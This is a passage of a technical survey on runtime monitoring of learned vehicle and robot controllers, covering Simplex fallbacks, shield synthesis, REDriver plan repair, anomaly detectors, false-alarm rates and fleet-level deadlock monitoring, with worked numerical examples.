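At 14 m/s the right-hand side is 1.4 + 0.015 + 7.15 + 14.6, or about 23.2 metres. This is 2 metres more than the stopping distance, which allows for one more interval under the learned controller. If the distance reading can be wrong by 0.4 metres, the switching point moves out to 23.6 metres.

The switching point depends heavily on the road. If rain reduces braking to 4 m/s², the monitor must switch to the fallback 34.1 metres before the line. If it still switched at 23.2 metres, the car would stop more than 8 metres past the line, even though the monitor and the fallback both worked as designed.

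Switching too early can also cause unnecessary hard braking. Suppose the learned controller brakes smoothly at 3.5 m/s² from 28 metres out and would stop exactly at the line. About 12 metres from the line, the car is still travelling at 9 m/s, and the condition above triggers. The formula assumes that the car might start accelerating again and that the brakes would then need half a second to act, so the fallback interrupts a normal stop. A better condition uses the command that the learned controller has proposed and accounts for the brakes already being on.

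Jäger and colleagues try to reduce such unnecessary switching without heavy computation at runtime. They calculate safe regions for different conditions in advance, and the monitor then combines the relevant ones. It can also choose among several fallback controllers. They tested the method in simulation and on a wheeled robot, where it protected a controller trained by imitation. The switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control commands.

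Some good fallback controllers are too complicated to prove safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks at runtime can replace that proof. In one of its case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. Jäger and colleagues warn that the checks may not finish by their deadline on a small onboard computer.

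A fallback is also useful when the learned component produces no answer in time. SANDRA, the system from the previous section that checks a language model's driving decisions, switches to its fail-safe trajectory if the model responds too late or the car loses its connection to the cloud (Lin and colleagues). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for any physical system that contains a large general-purpose model. There, testing helps set the switching thresholds, and formal verification supplies the constraints.

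### Switching back

In the traditional design, the fallback stays in control permanently after a switch, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. That is acceptable in a laboratory experiment, but a robotaxi would be of little use if one alarm left it driving on its fallback for the rest of the day.

If control returns as soon as the alarm clears, a car near the boundary may cross it repeatedly, causing the two controllers to alternate. Jäger and colleagues describe a similar effect, called chattering, in safety filters, which correct each command by as little as possible. Rapid corrections make the motion jerky and wear out the actuators.

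One remedy is to use separate thresholds for taking and returning control. Guan and Li's system estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the original controller will remain safe. It can start correcting when the estimate falls below 0.3 and stops only when it rises above 0.9. Another is to require a minimum time between switches.

Engineers could also blend the two controllers, giving the fallback more weight as the car approaches the boundary. This gives smoother commands but is harder to prove safe, because the two controllers' commands can cancel out. For example, if one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average can send the car straight at it.

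### Computing a shield as a game

Unlike a Simplex fallback, a shield leaves the learned controller in charge. *Shield synthesis*, which Bloem and colleagues introduced in 2015, generates the shield automatically from the rule. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains it as a two-player game. The opponent chooses what the environment does and what the learned controller proposes, however bad the proposal. The shield then chooses the action the system takes, and wins if the system never violates the rule.

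The solution works backwards from the violations:

1. Start with every state that does not already break the rule.
2. Remove each state in which the opponent has a move that leaves the shield with no action leading to a remaining state.
3. Repeat until no more states drop out. The remaining states form the *winning region*.
4. While the system runs, allow only actions that stay in the winning region, and replace any other action with the closest allowed one.

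For example, consider a car approaching a stop line on a road divided into cells. Its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step, the light shows red or green. The car lowers its speed by 1, holds it or raises it by 1, and then moves at the new speed. It crosses the line if it moves more cells than remain before the line. The rule forbids crossing on red.

| Speed | Removed in round 1 | Removed in round 2 | Cells needed to be safe |
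|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0 |
| 1 | None | None | 0 |
| 2 | 0 cells left | None | 1 |
| 3 | 0 or 1 cells left | 2 cells left | 3 |

At speed 2 with no cells left, the car moves at least one cell even if it brakes, so it crosses the line. At speed 3 with two cells left, braking brings it to the line at speed 2, a state that round 1 removed. Round 3 removes no more states.

The shield then only has to check which actions lead out of the winning region:

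| Situation | Brake | Hold speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cells left, speed 2, red | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 3 cells left, speed 3, red | Allowed | Blocked | Already at top speed |
| 2 cells left, speed 2, green | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |

If the car accelerated with five cells left, it would not cross the line in that step, but it could no longer avoid crossing if the light stayed red. With two cells left and the light green, the car may brake, or accelerate and cross while the light is still green. If it held its speed, it would reach the line at speed 2, and the light might turn red at the next step.

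The shield blocks a steady speed on green because of the assumption that the light can change from green to red without warning. If the light instead always shows amber for at least one step before red, and the car may cross on amber when it can't stop, then holding speed is safe and the shield allows it. This stronger assumption about the environment gives the car more freedom, but the guarantee no longer holds if a faulty light skips amber. A later section covers how to repair assumptions that turn out to be false.

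The guarantee also assumes that braking always lowers the speed by 1 and that the car reads the light, its distance and its speed correctly. The grid underestimates stopping distance because the example lowers the speed at the start of each step. If a cell is 5 metres long and a step lasts a second, a car at speed 3 (15 m/s) stops within 15 metres on the grid, but under constant braking at 5 m/s² it needs 22.5 metres. A practical shield would have to overestimate the distance instead.

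The method is attractive for neural networks because the shield depends on the rule, not on the size of the learned controller. It is harder to apply to continuous quantities. In a car engine example from Wu and colleagues, the error in the air-fuel ratio must stay below 0.2 in one mode and below 0.02 after a change to another. A shield that treats these limits as unrelated yes-or-no conditions may require an error that is both at least 0.2 and below 0.02, which is impossible. Wu and colleagues exclude such combinations when they compute the winning region. They also prefer corrections that continue the signal's recent course, since a value that satisfies the rule can still be an abrupt jump.

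Timing also matters, because a rule can be broken between two readings. The enforcer in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) can suppress a command, delay it or insert a new one between readings. In the paper's example, a car must stay more than 10 metres behind another that travels at a constant 50 km/h, but its faulty controller keeps accelerating. The enforcer delays one command by 0.29 seconds, inserts a command to hold speed, later suppresses another acceleration, and then slows the car, which keeps the gap safe.

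This enforcer starts slowing the car very early, when the gap is about 70 metres. Between 6 and 9 seconds the gap shrinks from 95.6 to 79.2 metres, so the car is closing at about 5.5 m/s. At the example's maximum braking of 3 m/s², it could match the speed of the car ahead while the gap shrank by only about 5 metres, so it could wait until the gap was about 15 metres before braking. Slowing early leaves room in case the car ahead brakes, though the example assumes it never does.

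### How REDriver repairs a plan

REDriver changes the planned trajectory before hard braking becomes the only option. Sun and colleagues placed it between Apollo's planner and controller. Their worked example uses the original red-light formula, which applies within 2 metres of the stop line. As the car approaches, the robustness is therefore the distance to the line minus 2 metres.

| Time | Planned distance to line | Predicted light | Robustness up to this time |
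|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 44 m | Green | 42 |
| 2 s | 30.66 m | Amber | 28.66 |
| 4 s | 19.17 m | Amber | 17.17 |
| 6 s | 8.15 m | Amber | 6.15 |
| 8 s | 0.75 m past | Red | 0 |

A robustness of 0 counts as a violation. REDriver acts before the value gets that low, because the predictions may be wrong. In this example it repairs any plan whose robustness falls below 10:

1. It finds the earliest point at which the robustness is below the threshold. Here that is 6 seconds, with a value of 6.15.
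2. It computes the gradient of the robustness with respect to each variable, which is how fast the robustness changes when that variable changes. Minimums and maximums have corners where the gradient jumps, so REDriver replaces them with smooth approximations.
3. It picks the variable with the largest gradient among those that the car can control. The distances to the stop line and to the junction both have a gradient of 0.5, while the gradient for speed is almost zero.
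4. It divides the missing robustness by the gradient. This gives (10 − 6.15)/0.5 = 7.7 metres, so the planned position at 6 seconds moves back from 35.85 to 28.15 metres along the road.
5. If a change lowers the robustness, REDriver halves it until the robustness increases.

The repaired value is 13.85, well above the target of 10, because the method ignores the link between the distances to the stop line and the junction. The two distances are equal in this example, so moving the car back increases both, but the gradient of 0.5 describes the effect of changing only one. A shift of 3.85 metres would have been enough.

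Other links cause more trouble because REDriver leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. The car would have to cover 3.3 metres between 4 and 6 seconds and 16.6 metres between 6 and 8, at average speeds of 1.7 and 8.3 m/s, but the plan still lists speeds of 3.9 to 5.4 m/s at these points. Its last position is also still past the line while the light is red. Sun and colleagues treat Apollo's planner as a black box, and say that modelling all the links would essentially mean rebuilding it. They rely instead on Apollo to produce new plans continually. The changed position makes the car slow down, and the next plan starts from that lower speed.

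REDriver also relies on accurate sensor data, so it may leave a plan unrepaired if the camera software misclassifies the red light as green.

### REDriver's results

Sun and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 in three simulated junction scenarios, with 100 runs for each setting. They had chosen scenarios in which Apollo often broke the traffic-light rules, and they tried 13 thresholds from 0 to 1.2.

| | Double-lined junction | Single-direction junction | T-junction |
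|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, Apollo alone | 40 | 18 | 45 |
| Passes at the best threshold | 99 (at 0.7 and 0.9) | 96 (at 0.9) | 55 (at 0.6) |
| Passes at a threshold of 1.0 | 80 | 35 | 43 |
| Repairs per successful run at 0.9 | 40 | 15 | 32 |
| Repairs per successful run at 1.0 | 87 | 170 | 234 |

The large gains at the first two junctions came mainly from correcting Apollo's excessive caution. Apollo sometimes stopped at a green light when it had room to pass, and REDriver made it continue. Continuing satisfies the formula, but it is different from stopping a car that is about to run a red light.

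In the heavy traffic at the T-junction, Apollo sometimes issued its own stop command, which overrides the planned trajectory, so repairing the plan had no effect in those cases. The rise from 45 to 55 passes is also small enough to be chance, especially as 55 is the best of 13 results.

At thresholds of 1.0 and above, the gains shrank or disappeared. Sun and colleagues explain that many lawful trajectories have a robustness of exactly 1, so a threshold of 1.0 makes REDriver repair plans that need no repair. At the T-junction, it altered 52% of all plans at this threshold, compared with 8% at 0.9, and Apollo passed slightly fewer runs with REDriver than without it. The best threshold at the single-direction junction was 0.9, only one step below this drop, so an engineer who chose it from the pass rates alone would have little margin for a small change in the planner or the units.

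Speed was not the problem. Checking a plan took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12.

### What later repair methods changed

REDriver's developers now regard runtime repair as a last resort. In Sun and colleagues' *FixDrive* tests, REDriver passed every run in two of eight scenes, 60% and 85% of runs in two others, and none in the remaining four. In one of those four, Apollo turned across the path of an oncoming car because it predicted the car would not get in its way. REDriver relied on the same prediction, so it couldn't correct the decision.

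FixDrive instead works after the drive. It finds the moment of the violation and an earlier near miss, and gives pictures of both to GPT-4, which writes a new driving rule. For the turning accident, the rule made Apollo keep larger distances whenever another vehicle was within 10 metres ahead. Writing a rule took less than 15 minutes and cost about $0.08.

FixDrive found a rule that passed every run in each of the eight scenes. This result leaves out the suggested rules that failed. Between 15% and 100% of the suggestions worked, depending on the scene, so engineers have to test each one in a simulator before using it. Sun and colleagues also tuned the near-miss threshold on these scenes, and only one of the seven values they tried worked in all eight.

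*ADReFT* (2025) still makes repairs at runtime but trains a model to choose them. It also measures "intensity", or how far the repairs depart from the original driving decisions, so a system that prevents collisions by constantly overriding those decisions would score badly.

Guan and Li's method, from November 2026, identifies the states in which a repair is worth making. It first estimates the *feasible set*, the states from which the original controller will stay safe if nothing disturbs it. It then finds *recoverable* states, which lie outside that set but from which corrected driving can safely bring the car back into it. A second network learns corrections for these states, and the original controller resumes once the car is back in the feasible set. The correction only has to return the car to a state that the original controller can handle, whereas the fallback in a Simplex system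 has to be safe by itself.

In theory, this guarantees safety after any disturbance that leaves the car in one of the two sets. But neural networks estimate both sets, so the guarantee depends on how accurate their estimates are. The training objective also doesn't reward making an unavoidable collision less severe, even though a simple emergency brake would do that.

Guan and Li tested the method on 1,708 simulated scenarios and compared it with retraining the whole controller on the same data. They counted a scenario as unsafe if the car collided or left the drivable area.

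| | Original controller | With corrections | Fully retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, of 244 originally unsafe scenarios | – | 117 (48.0%) | 111 (45.5%) |
| Still safe, of 1,464 originally safe scenarios | – | 1,451 (99.1%) | 871 (59.5%) |
| Unsafe in total | 244 | 140 | 726 |

Both methods repaired nearly half of the unsafe scenarios, but retraining made the controller much worse overall. In the scenarios that were originally safe, the corrections were active only 1.19% of the time.

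### When intervention does harm

Even this selective method made 13 safe scenarios unsafe. It intervened in about 85 of the originally safe scenarios and left the car's driving unchanged in the rest. If the simulator is repeatable, all 13 failures came from those 85, so unnecessary intervention caused a collision or a departure from the road in about 15% of them.

Whether the corrections improve safety overall depends on how often the original controller is unsafe. In the test, it was unsafe in one scenario in seven. If it were unsafe in only one in 1,000 on real roads, and the corrections repaired and caused failures at the same rates as in the test, they would repair 48 of every 100,000 scenarios and make about 890 others unsafe. At those rates, they would repair more scenarios than they made unsafe only if the original controller were unsafe in at least 1.8% of them. The test set favours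 rare and hazardous situations, so unnecessary interventions are probably much less frequent and less harmful in ordinary traffic. An operator would need to know how often they occur there before switching the system on, and the section on testing covers how to measure false alarms.

Defenders of runtime intervention can reply that these problems come from poor switching conditions. Separate thresholds for taking and returning control prevent rapid alternation, and better estimates of the safe region prevent premature switching. REDriver's results partly support this. At the first two junctions, its gains were largest at thresholds between 0.2 and 0.9 and shrank when it began repairing lawful plans. The T-junction results show no such clear pattern, because passes also fell slightly below Apollo's own 45 at thresholds of 0 (41) and 0.9 (42). Engineers would also have to find the right threshold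 before release, and one that works in a simulator may not work in denser traffic or after an update to the planner.

A good monitor can also hide a weak controller. At the double-lined junction, with a threshold of 0.9, REDriver made about 40 repairs in a 45-second run. The pass rate was 99%, and anyone who looked only at that number would conclude that Apollo handled the junction well. If a sensor fault disabled the monitor, the pass rate would fall back to 40%.

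Phan and colleagues address this by using interventions to improve the controller. After their system switches to the fallback, it retrains the neural controller and later returns control to it. They report that this made the controller safer without greatly reducing its performance in tests that included a ground rover and an artificial pancreas. Retraining does not always work this well. Guan and Li's retrained controller could no longer handle 40% of the scenarios that had been safe before. A retrained controller therefore needs to be tested on ordinary driving as well as on the failures.

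The simpler safeguard is to log every intervention, including successful ones, and to report how the learned controller performs in simulation with the monitor switched off. A fallback that takes over at every second junction, rather than once in 10,000 kilometres, is more than a safety device. It is doing part of the driving, so engineers should test it as a driving system.

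## Detecting anomalies that no rule describes

A monitor built from rules reports nothing when a car encounters a situation that the monitor's engineers never considered, such as a truck carrying a load of traffic lights. An anomaly detector needs no rule for that situation because it compares what it observes with a reference set of normal behaviour, such as recorded drives that ended without an incident. An *anomaly* is a departure from that set.

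The reference set determines what counts as an anomaly. Snow is anomalous if all the reference recordings come from Phoenix, but not if some come from Oslo. The engineers also have to choose a distance measure and a threshold, and they can set the threshold with the conformal method described earlier.

| Kind of anomaly | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual input | A camera image unlike any in the recordings | A bad decision in a familiar scene |
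| Unusual internal activity | A network classifies a light as red, but its neurons respond differently from usual | A confident mistake that looks normal inside the network |
| Disagreement | Lidar detects an object where the camera software finds none | An error that both share |
| Failing task progress | The car has stood still for two minutes on a clear road | A failure that happens quickly |

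### Unusual does not mean unsafe

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Advani, Hogale and Kumar tested how well unusual activity inside VAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images, predicts driving errors. They counted a plan as a failure if it was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path or led to a collision that the human avoided. They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is chance. The detector for unusual camera features scored 0.500, and the detector for unusual features in the network's top-down view of the scene scored 0.526.

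The result was different for LaneSegNet, a network that draws lane maps. Unusual top-down features predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.729. Unusual scenes may well make lanes harder to draw, whereas a planner can also fail in ordinary traffic. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined simulated collisions of another driving network, DiffusionDrive, and found that the network had detected the other road user in 95.9% of them.

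Systems also succeed in unusual situations. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), Römer, Kobras and colleagues changed block sizes, target positions and other details of robot tasks. The robots still completed some of the altered tasks, but one detector based on distance from the training data flagged about 76% of all successful runs.

### How the main detectors work

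That detector, PCA-kmeans, works in four steps:

1. Pass images from successful runs through the robot's image encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers called an *embedding*.
2. Reduce each embedding to the few directions in which the data vary most, and group similar ones into clusters.
3. During a new run, measure the distance from the current embedding to the nearest cluster centre.
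4. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds the threshold.

Römer and colleagues use random network distillation instead. They give one network random weights and freeze it, then train a second network to copy its outputs on familiar data. The second network hasn't been trained to copy the first on unfamiliar data, so their outputs differ there. The size of the difference is the anomaly score.

SelfOracle, introduced in the first section, scores each image by its reconstruction error. Its network compresses the image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code, and the error is the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. If this error is averaged over all pixels, small hazards barely affect it. A pedestrian who fills 50 by 100 pixels takes up only 0.24% of a 1920 by 1080 image, whereas snowfall can change almost every pixel.

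Another detector checks whether a network's activations stay within the ranges seen in training. For each class, such as "red light", engineers record the lowest and highest value of every neuron in one layer over the training images that the network classified correctly. Together, these ranges form a box. Suppose one neuron ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 and another from 1.1 to 1.6. If the network classifies a new image as "red light" with values of 0.5 and 2.3, the second value is outside the box and the detector raises an alarm. The check takes only two comparisons per neuron. However, a single odd training image can stretch the box, and a large box contains combinations of values that never occurred together. Engineers can reduce the second problem by clustering the activations first and drawing a smaller box around each cluster.

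Ahmed, Nag and colleagues make internal activity easier to interpret in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026). Their system, MIND, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They name a feature only if it reliably matches a concept, such as "gripper near bowl", and check the name on new runs. If the feature for closing the gripper is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, MIND can report that the robot decided to close its gripper too early. Unlike the detectors above, MIND also learns from recorded failures.

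Disagreement can come from two sensors, from several models, or from one model that produces several answers. Römer and colleagues sample many possible actions from the same robot controller. A large spread doesn't necessarily indicate confusion, because a robot may be able to pass an obstacle on either side. They therefore sort the sampled actions into bins and compute the entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

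where pᵢ is the share of samples in bin i. If five of ten samples go left and five go right, in two tight groups, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.7. If all ten land in different bins, it is ln 10, or about 2.3. Agreement is weaker evidence than it appears when models learned from the same data, since they may all make the same mistake.

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can judge a scene using general knowledge. If asked about the truck, it might answer that the truck's traffic lights are not directing any traffic. The Sentinel system, described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), uses such a model to judge whether a robot is making progress on its task, and a separate statistical test to detect erratic actions. Raising an alarm when either detector is triggered can increase false alarms. Römer and colleagues object that vision-language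 models are slow and detect errors only after the errors become visible.

### Temporal formulas over images

Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues combine embeddings with explicit rules in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026). A predicate such as "the gripper is holding the object" normally needs its own detector. Embedding temporal logic (ETL) replaces the detector with reference images that show the condition. The monitor encodes the current image as z and finds its distance to the nearest reference embedding:

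δ(z) = min d(z, z_ref)

The predicate is true if δ(z) is at most a threshold ε, and its robustness is ε − δ(z). Engineers then combine predicates with "always", "eventually" and "until" as usual. For example, they could use photographs of coned-off lanes to write a rule about closed lanes without building a cone detector.

In one of Kapoor and colleagues' examples, the rule is that the object always remains ungrasped, and the threshold ε is 0.409. Over four frames, the distance to the reference images is 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The last distance exceeds the threshold, so the monitor reports a violation, and the robot has in fact grasped the object in that frame.

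The monitor has only two verdicts, so it treats "eventually reaches the goal" as violated until the robot gets there. Bauer and colleagues avoid this confusion with a third verdict, "undecided".

The first experiment used 100 runs of a simulated vehicle on a flat surface. The predicate for a forbidden zone detected 94% of the frames in which the vehicle was inside the zone, but 31% of the frames it flagged were false alarms. A conformal threshold, intended to reduce missed detections, raised the detection rate for a goal area from 83% to 93% but lowered the rate for the forbidden zone, where a miss matters more, from 94% to 92%.

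Kapoor and colleagues compared F1 scores on simulated robot arms. The F1 score combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with the detection rate. ETL averaged 0.817 over three tasks, compared with 0.790 for the better of two anomaly detectors. It scored clearly higher on stacking blocks, slightly higher on sorting them, and lower on a pick-and-place task.

They also tested ETL on five recordings of real robots from the DROID dataset. ETL identified the phases of each task with a mean F1 of 0.813, against 0.390 for the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-2B. Qwen2-VL-2B is a small model from 2024, so the comparison shows little about current vision-language models. ETL may also have benefited from having an encoder trained on DROID. It got the order of the phases wrong in one recording, where the encoder represented different phases similarly.

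A further test on DROID exposed a more serious failure. The predicate "the robot has released the object" detected every release, but its precision was only 0.162, because an open gripper looks much the same before a grasp as after a release. It missed no releases yet agreed with the correct label in only 16.3% of frames, so it must have returned true in almost every frame. Kapoor and colleagues report that the monitor still confirmed the order "hold, then release" in every episode. But they had selected only episodes with this sequence, so a monitor that always answered "yes" would have scored the same.

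### Detection rates and warning times

Römer and colleagues' detector, FIPER, raises an alarm only when the observations are unusual and the sampled actions also have high entropy. It needs 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, but no recorded failures. *EvoEye*'s monitor takes data from the perception, prediction, planning and control modules of the Apollo driving system and learns to predict collisions in the next 3 seconds.

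| Monitor and test | Failures detected | False alarms | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, five robot tasks | 91% of failed runs | 35% of successful runs | On average 30% of the way through the maximum run time |
| MIND, four simulated robot tasks | 99% of failed runs | 3% of successful runs | Median of 10 steps after the failure began |
| MIND, real robot at a stove | 8 of 11 failed runs | 1 successful run | Median of 2 s before the operator stopped the arm |
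| EvoEye, simulated highway | 47% of unsafe frames | About 5% of safe frames | Mean of 2.3 s before the collision |
| EvoEye, simulated junction | 76% of unsafe frames | About 5% of safe frames | Mean of 2.5 s before the collision |

The robot studies count whole runs and *EvoEye* counts frames, so the rates aren't directly comparable. EvoEye's warning times exclude the collisions it missed. At 30 m/s, a 2.3-second warning is enough to slow down considerably but not to stop. On a second real task, stacking cups, MIND caught every failure involving the second cup and none involving the first. Ahmed and colleagues explain that the first-cup failures ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned.

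High detection rates can also result from the way a test ends. In many robot tests, a successful run stops when the task is done, while a failed run continues to a time limit. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined this effect by using a clock as the monitor. The clock reads no sensors and raises an alarm when a run has lasted longer than most successful ones. On a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, the clock's balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs left unflagged) was 97%, compared with 71% for FIPER. In a controlled test with 816 new runs, changing only the rule for ending a run raised the clock's score from 50% to 96.5%.

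But the clock's alarms come late. When Li and colleagues gave more credit for early detection, the clock never scored significantly better than FIPER. They also ran a comparison limited to runs that were still going at the same moment, where the clock can score no better than 50%. A quarter of the way through, FIPER scored between 53% and 67% on the four tasks with enough runs to judge. FIPER therefore detects something besides elapsed time, but much less than its headline figures suggest. Ahmed and colleagues tried a similar clock, which raised its alarm 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 steps for MIND.

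Advani and colleagues found a comparable shortcut in driving. The navigation command alone, such as "turn left", predicted errors in the planned heading with an AUROC of 0.795, because most of these errors happen in turns. When only sharp turns were considered, every monitor they tested performed close to chance.

The same study also tested whether a monitor needs access to the network's internals. A monitor trained on VAD's internal planning features predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.844. One that used only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path reached 0.900, and adding the internal features brought no improvement. This result helps manufacturers that buy their driving network from a supplier and may not have access to its internals. The study covered only two networks and simple monitors, so more complex monitors might still benefit from the internal features.

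### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one frame in 10,000 is hazardous, and a detector flags 99% of hazardous frames and 1% of safe ones. In a million frames:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 99 | 1 |
| Safe | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are correct, or about 1%. At ten frames a second, the detector raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. *EvoEye*'s highway test shows a milder form of the same effect. A collision was imminent in 2.7% of all frames, and in only about 20% of the flagged frames. At the junction, where 8.7% of frames were unsafe and the detection rate was higher, 56% of the flagged frames were unsafe.

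One remedy is to require several alarms in a row. If each hazard lasted at least three frames and errors in successive frames were independent, three consecutive alarms would occur in 97% of hazardous cases (0.99³) and one in a million safe ones (0.01³). About 99% of these triple alarms would be correct.

But successive frames show nearly the same scene. If low sun causes a false alarm in one frame, it will probably cause another a tenth of a second later. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another. Then 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81%, of safe frames start a run of three false alarms. Even if the detector still catches 97% of the hazards, only about 1.2% of the triple alarms are correct, barely more than for single alarms.

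Combining frames removes brief glitches, but waiting for more frames also causes misses. Römer and colleagues found that a detector that scored each moment separately flagged most successful runs, and that adding up scores over a sliding window greatly reduced these false alarms. When *EvoEye* required ten consecutive warnings instead of one, the share of highway collisions detected fell from 81% to 35% for its own monitor and from 97% to 12% for SelfOracle.

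Adding a second detector that makes different mistakes helps more than checking another frame with the first. FIPER therefore combines a score based on observations with one based on actions. With the same type of threshold, a version that raised an alarm when either score was high caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successful runs, compared with 35% for the version that required both scores to be high.

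How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the system does when an alarm is raised. In *RESCUE* (2026), Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues restarted simulated robot runs from saved moments to compare outcomes with and without an intervention. When the intervention was to stop and reset the robot, even an idealised detector could raise false alarms in only 2.0 to 3.3% of cases before the harm from unnecessary resets outweighed the benefit of the useful ones. A car maker would weigh false alarms against missed failures differently, because a missed failure can kill someone, but false alarms are also dangerous if they trigger hard braking.

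### Turning a repeated anomaly into a rule

An anomaly that keeps recurring can become an explicit rule. Suppose a detector repeatedly flags drives in which cones close the car's lane. An analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Group similar alarms and watch the recordings.
2. Decide whether the car's behaviour was dangerous or just rare. Harmless cases can go into the reference set.
3. Define a predicate for the situation, either with a cone detector or with the flagged images as ETL references.
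4. Write a formula, such as □(cones-ahead → ◇[0,T] left-lane), which means that whenever cones close the lane ahead, the car leaves that lane within T seconds.
5. Run the formula on old recordings, including ones in which the car behaved correctly.

Specification mining automates part of step 4. In its simplest form, the analyst supplies the formula with T left open, and a program finds the smallest T for which every normal recording satisfies the formula. If the car took 2.1, 2.8, 3.0, 3.4 and 6.5 seconds to leave the lane in five recordings, the program returns 6.5. More advanced programs also search for the structure of the formula, or for a formula that separates recordings labelled "good" from those labelled "bad".

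The result depends on whether the recordings are normal. Suppose that in the 6.5-second recording the car drove through the cones before changing lanes, but hit nobody. The mined rule then permits the behaviour it should forbid. Discarding the slowest recording would lower the limit to 3.4 seconds, but in another dataset the slowest drive might be a lawful one in which the car waited for a gap in traffic. The times alone don't distinguish these cases, so someone has to watch the recording.

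Frequent faults are harder to spot because they look like normal behaviour. Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. A program that mined rules from such a fleet's logs could produce a rule that allows a car to pass a stopped school bus after stopping briefly. An anomaly detector retrained on the same logs would gradually stop flagging the manoeuvre. Keeping only the logs of successful runs doesn't solve this if "successful" means that the car arrived without a collision.

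Language models can also propose rules. Zheng and colleagues recommend checking these proposals for correct syntax, consistent types, satisfiability, a link to the system's requirements and agreement with observed behaviour. A rule learned from a common fault easily passes the last check, since the fault is part of the observed behaviour. The requirements check is the most likely to expose the fault, because the analyst has to compare the mined rule with the school-bus law. The analyst should therefore trace each mined rule to a legal or safety requirement before submitting it for approval, and keep a set of vetted recordings that no automatic update can change.

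## Detecting emergent behaviour in groups and fleets

The rules and detectors described so far check one vehicle at a time, but several vehicles can each behave correctly and still cause problems together. *Emergent behaviour* is a pattern in a group that is neither stated in the rules for its members nor obvious from them. One example is a traffic jam that forms without an accident or a roadblock.

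People also call a single system's behaviour emergent when it learns an unexpected strategy, such as a car creeping into junctions because other drivers then give way. That strategy shows up in the car's own trace, so an engineer can write a rule against it and a single-system anomaly detector may flag it, whereas a group pattern may leave nothing unusual in any one trace.

### Four cars at a crossing

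Suppose four cars arrive at the same moment at a crossing without lights or signs, one from each direction. Each car has to yield to the car on its right:

□(car waiting on the right → ¬enter)

| Car from the | Yields to the car from the | Enters | Local verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | East | No | No violation |
| East | North | No | No violation |
| North | West | No | No violation |
| West | South | No | No violation |

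The cars wait for each other in a circle, so none of them moves. The local monitors stay silent because a stationary car can't break a rule against entering. The failure appears only in a property of the group:

□(some car is waiting → ◇[0,30] some car enters)

A monitor for this formula reports a violation after 30 seconds without movement. With only three cars, one has an empty road on its right and goes first, and the others follow, so engineers who tested the rule with up to three cars would never find the problem.

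A local deadline, "each car enters within 30 seconds", would also raise an alarm here. But it would do the same when the crossing is working normally and a single car is waiting for a steady stream of traffic from the right. The group property holds in that case because other cars keep entering.

### From a measure to a group verdict

To monitor a group, engineers first choose a measure. At the crossing, it is the time since a car last entered. For a drone swarm, it might be the smallest distance between any two drones, and for a robotaxi fleet, the number of cars that have stood still for two minutes. The engineers then write a property over all the agents and decide where to evaluate it.

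A central monitor collects every car's observations, merges them into one trace and checks the formula as usual. This is simple but takes many messages. Four cars that each report ten times a second send 1,200 messages in 30 seconds.

A decentralised monitor lets the cars exchange partial verdicts instead. At the crossing, each car can report "yes" or "no" on whether it has entered in the last 30 seconds. One "yes" shows that traffic is moving, so there is a violation only if all four cars answer "no". Most formulas are harder to split between cars. In *Decentralised LTL Monitoring* (2011), each local monitor simplifies the formula using its own observations and passes on the part it can't resolve. To reach a verdict in simulations, this method needed traces about 5% longer on average than a central monitor did.

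Late messages delay the verdict further. If a message can take 2 seconds to arrive, the monitor can't report a deadlock until 32 seconds have passed, since a car may have entered at 29 seconds. The cars' clocks also have to agree. *Decentralized Stream Runtime Verification for Timed Asynchronous Networks* (Danielsson and Sánchez, 2023) assumes that clocks differ by much less than one monitoring cycle. The assumption is reasonable for a 30-second deadline, but much harder to ensure for a braking decision.

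Lost messages can leave the monitor without a verdict:

| South | East | North | West | Has some car entered in the last 30 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | No, so the property is violated |
| Yes | Lost | Lost | Lost | Yes |
| No | No | No | Lost | Unknown |

If the monitor assumed that a car had not moved when its message was lost, it would report a false deadlock whenever the one car that moved had a bad connection. If it assumed that the car had moved, one broken radio would hide every deadlock.

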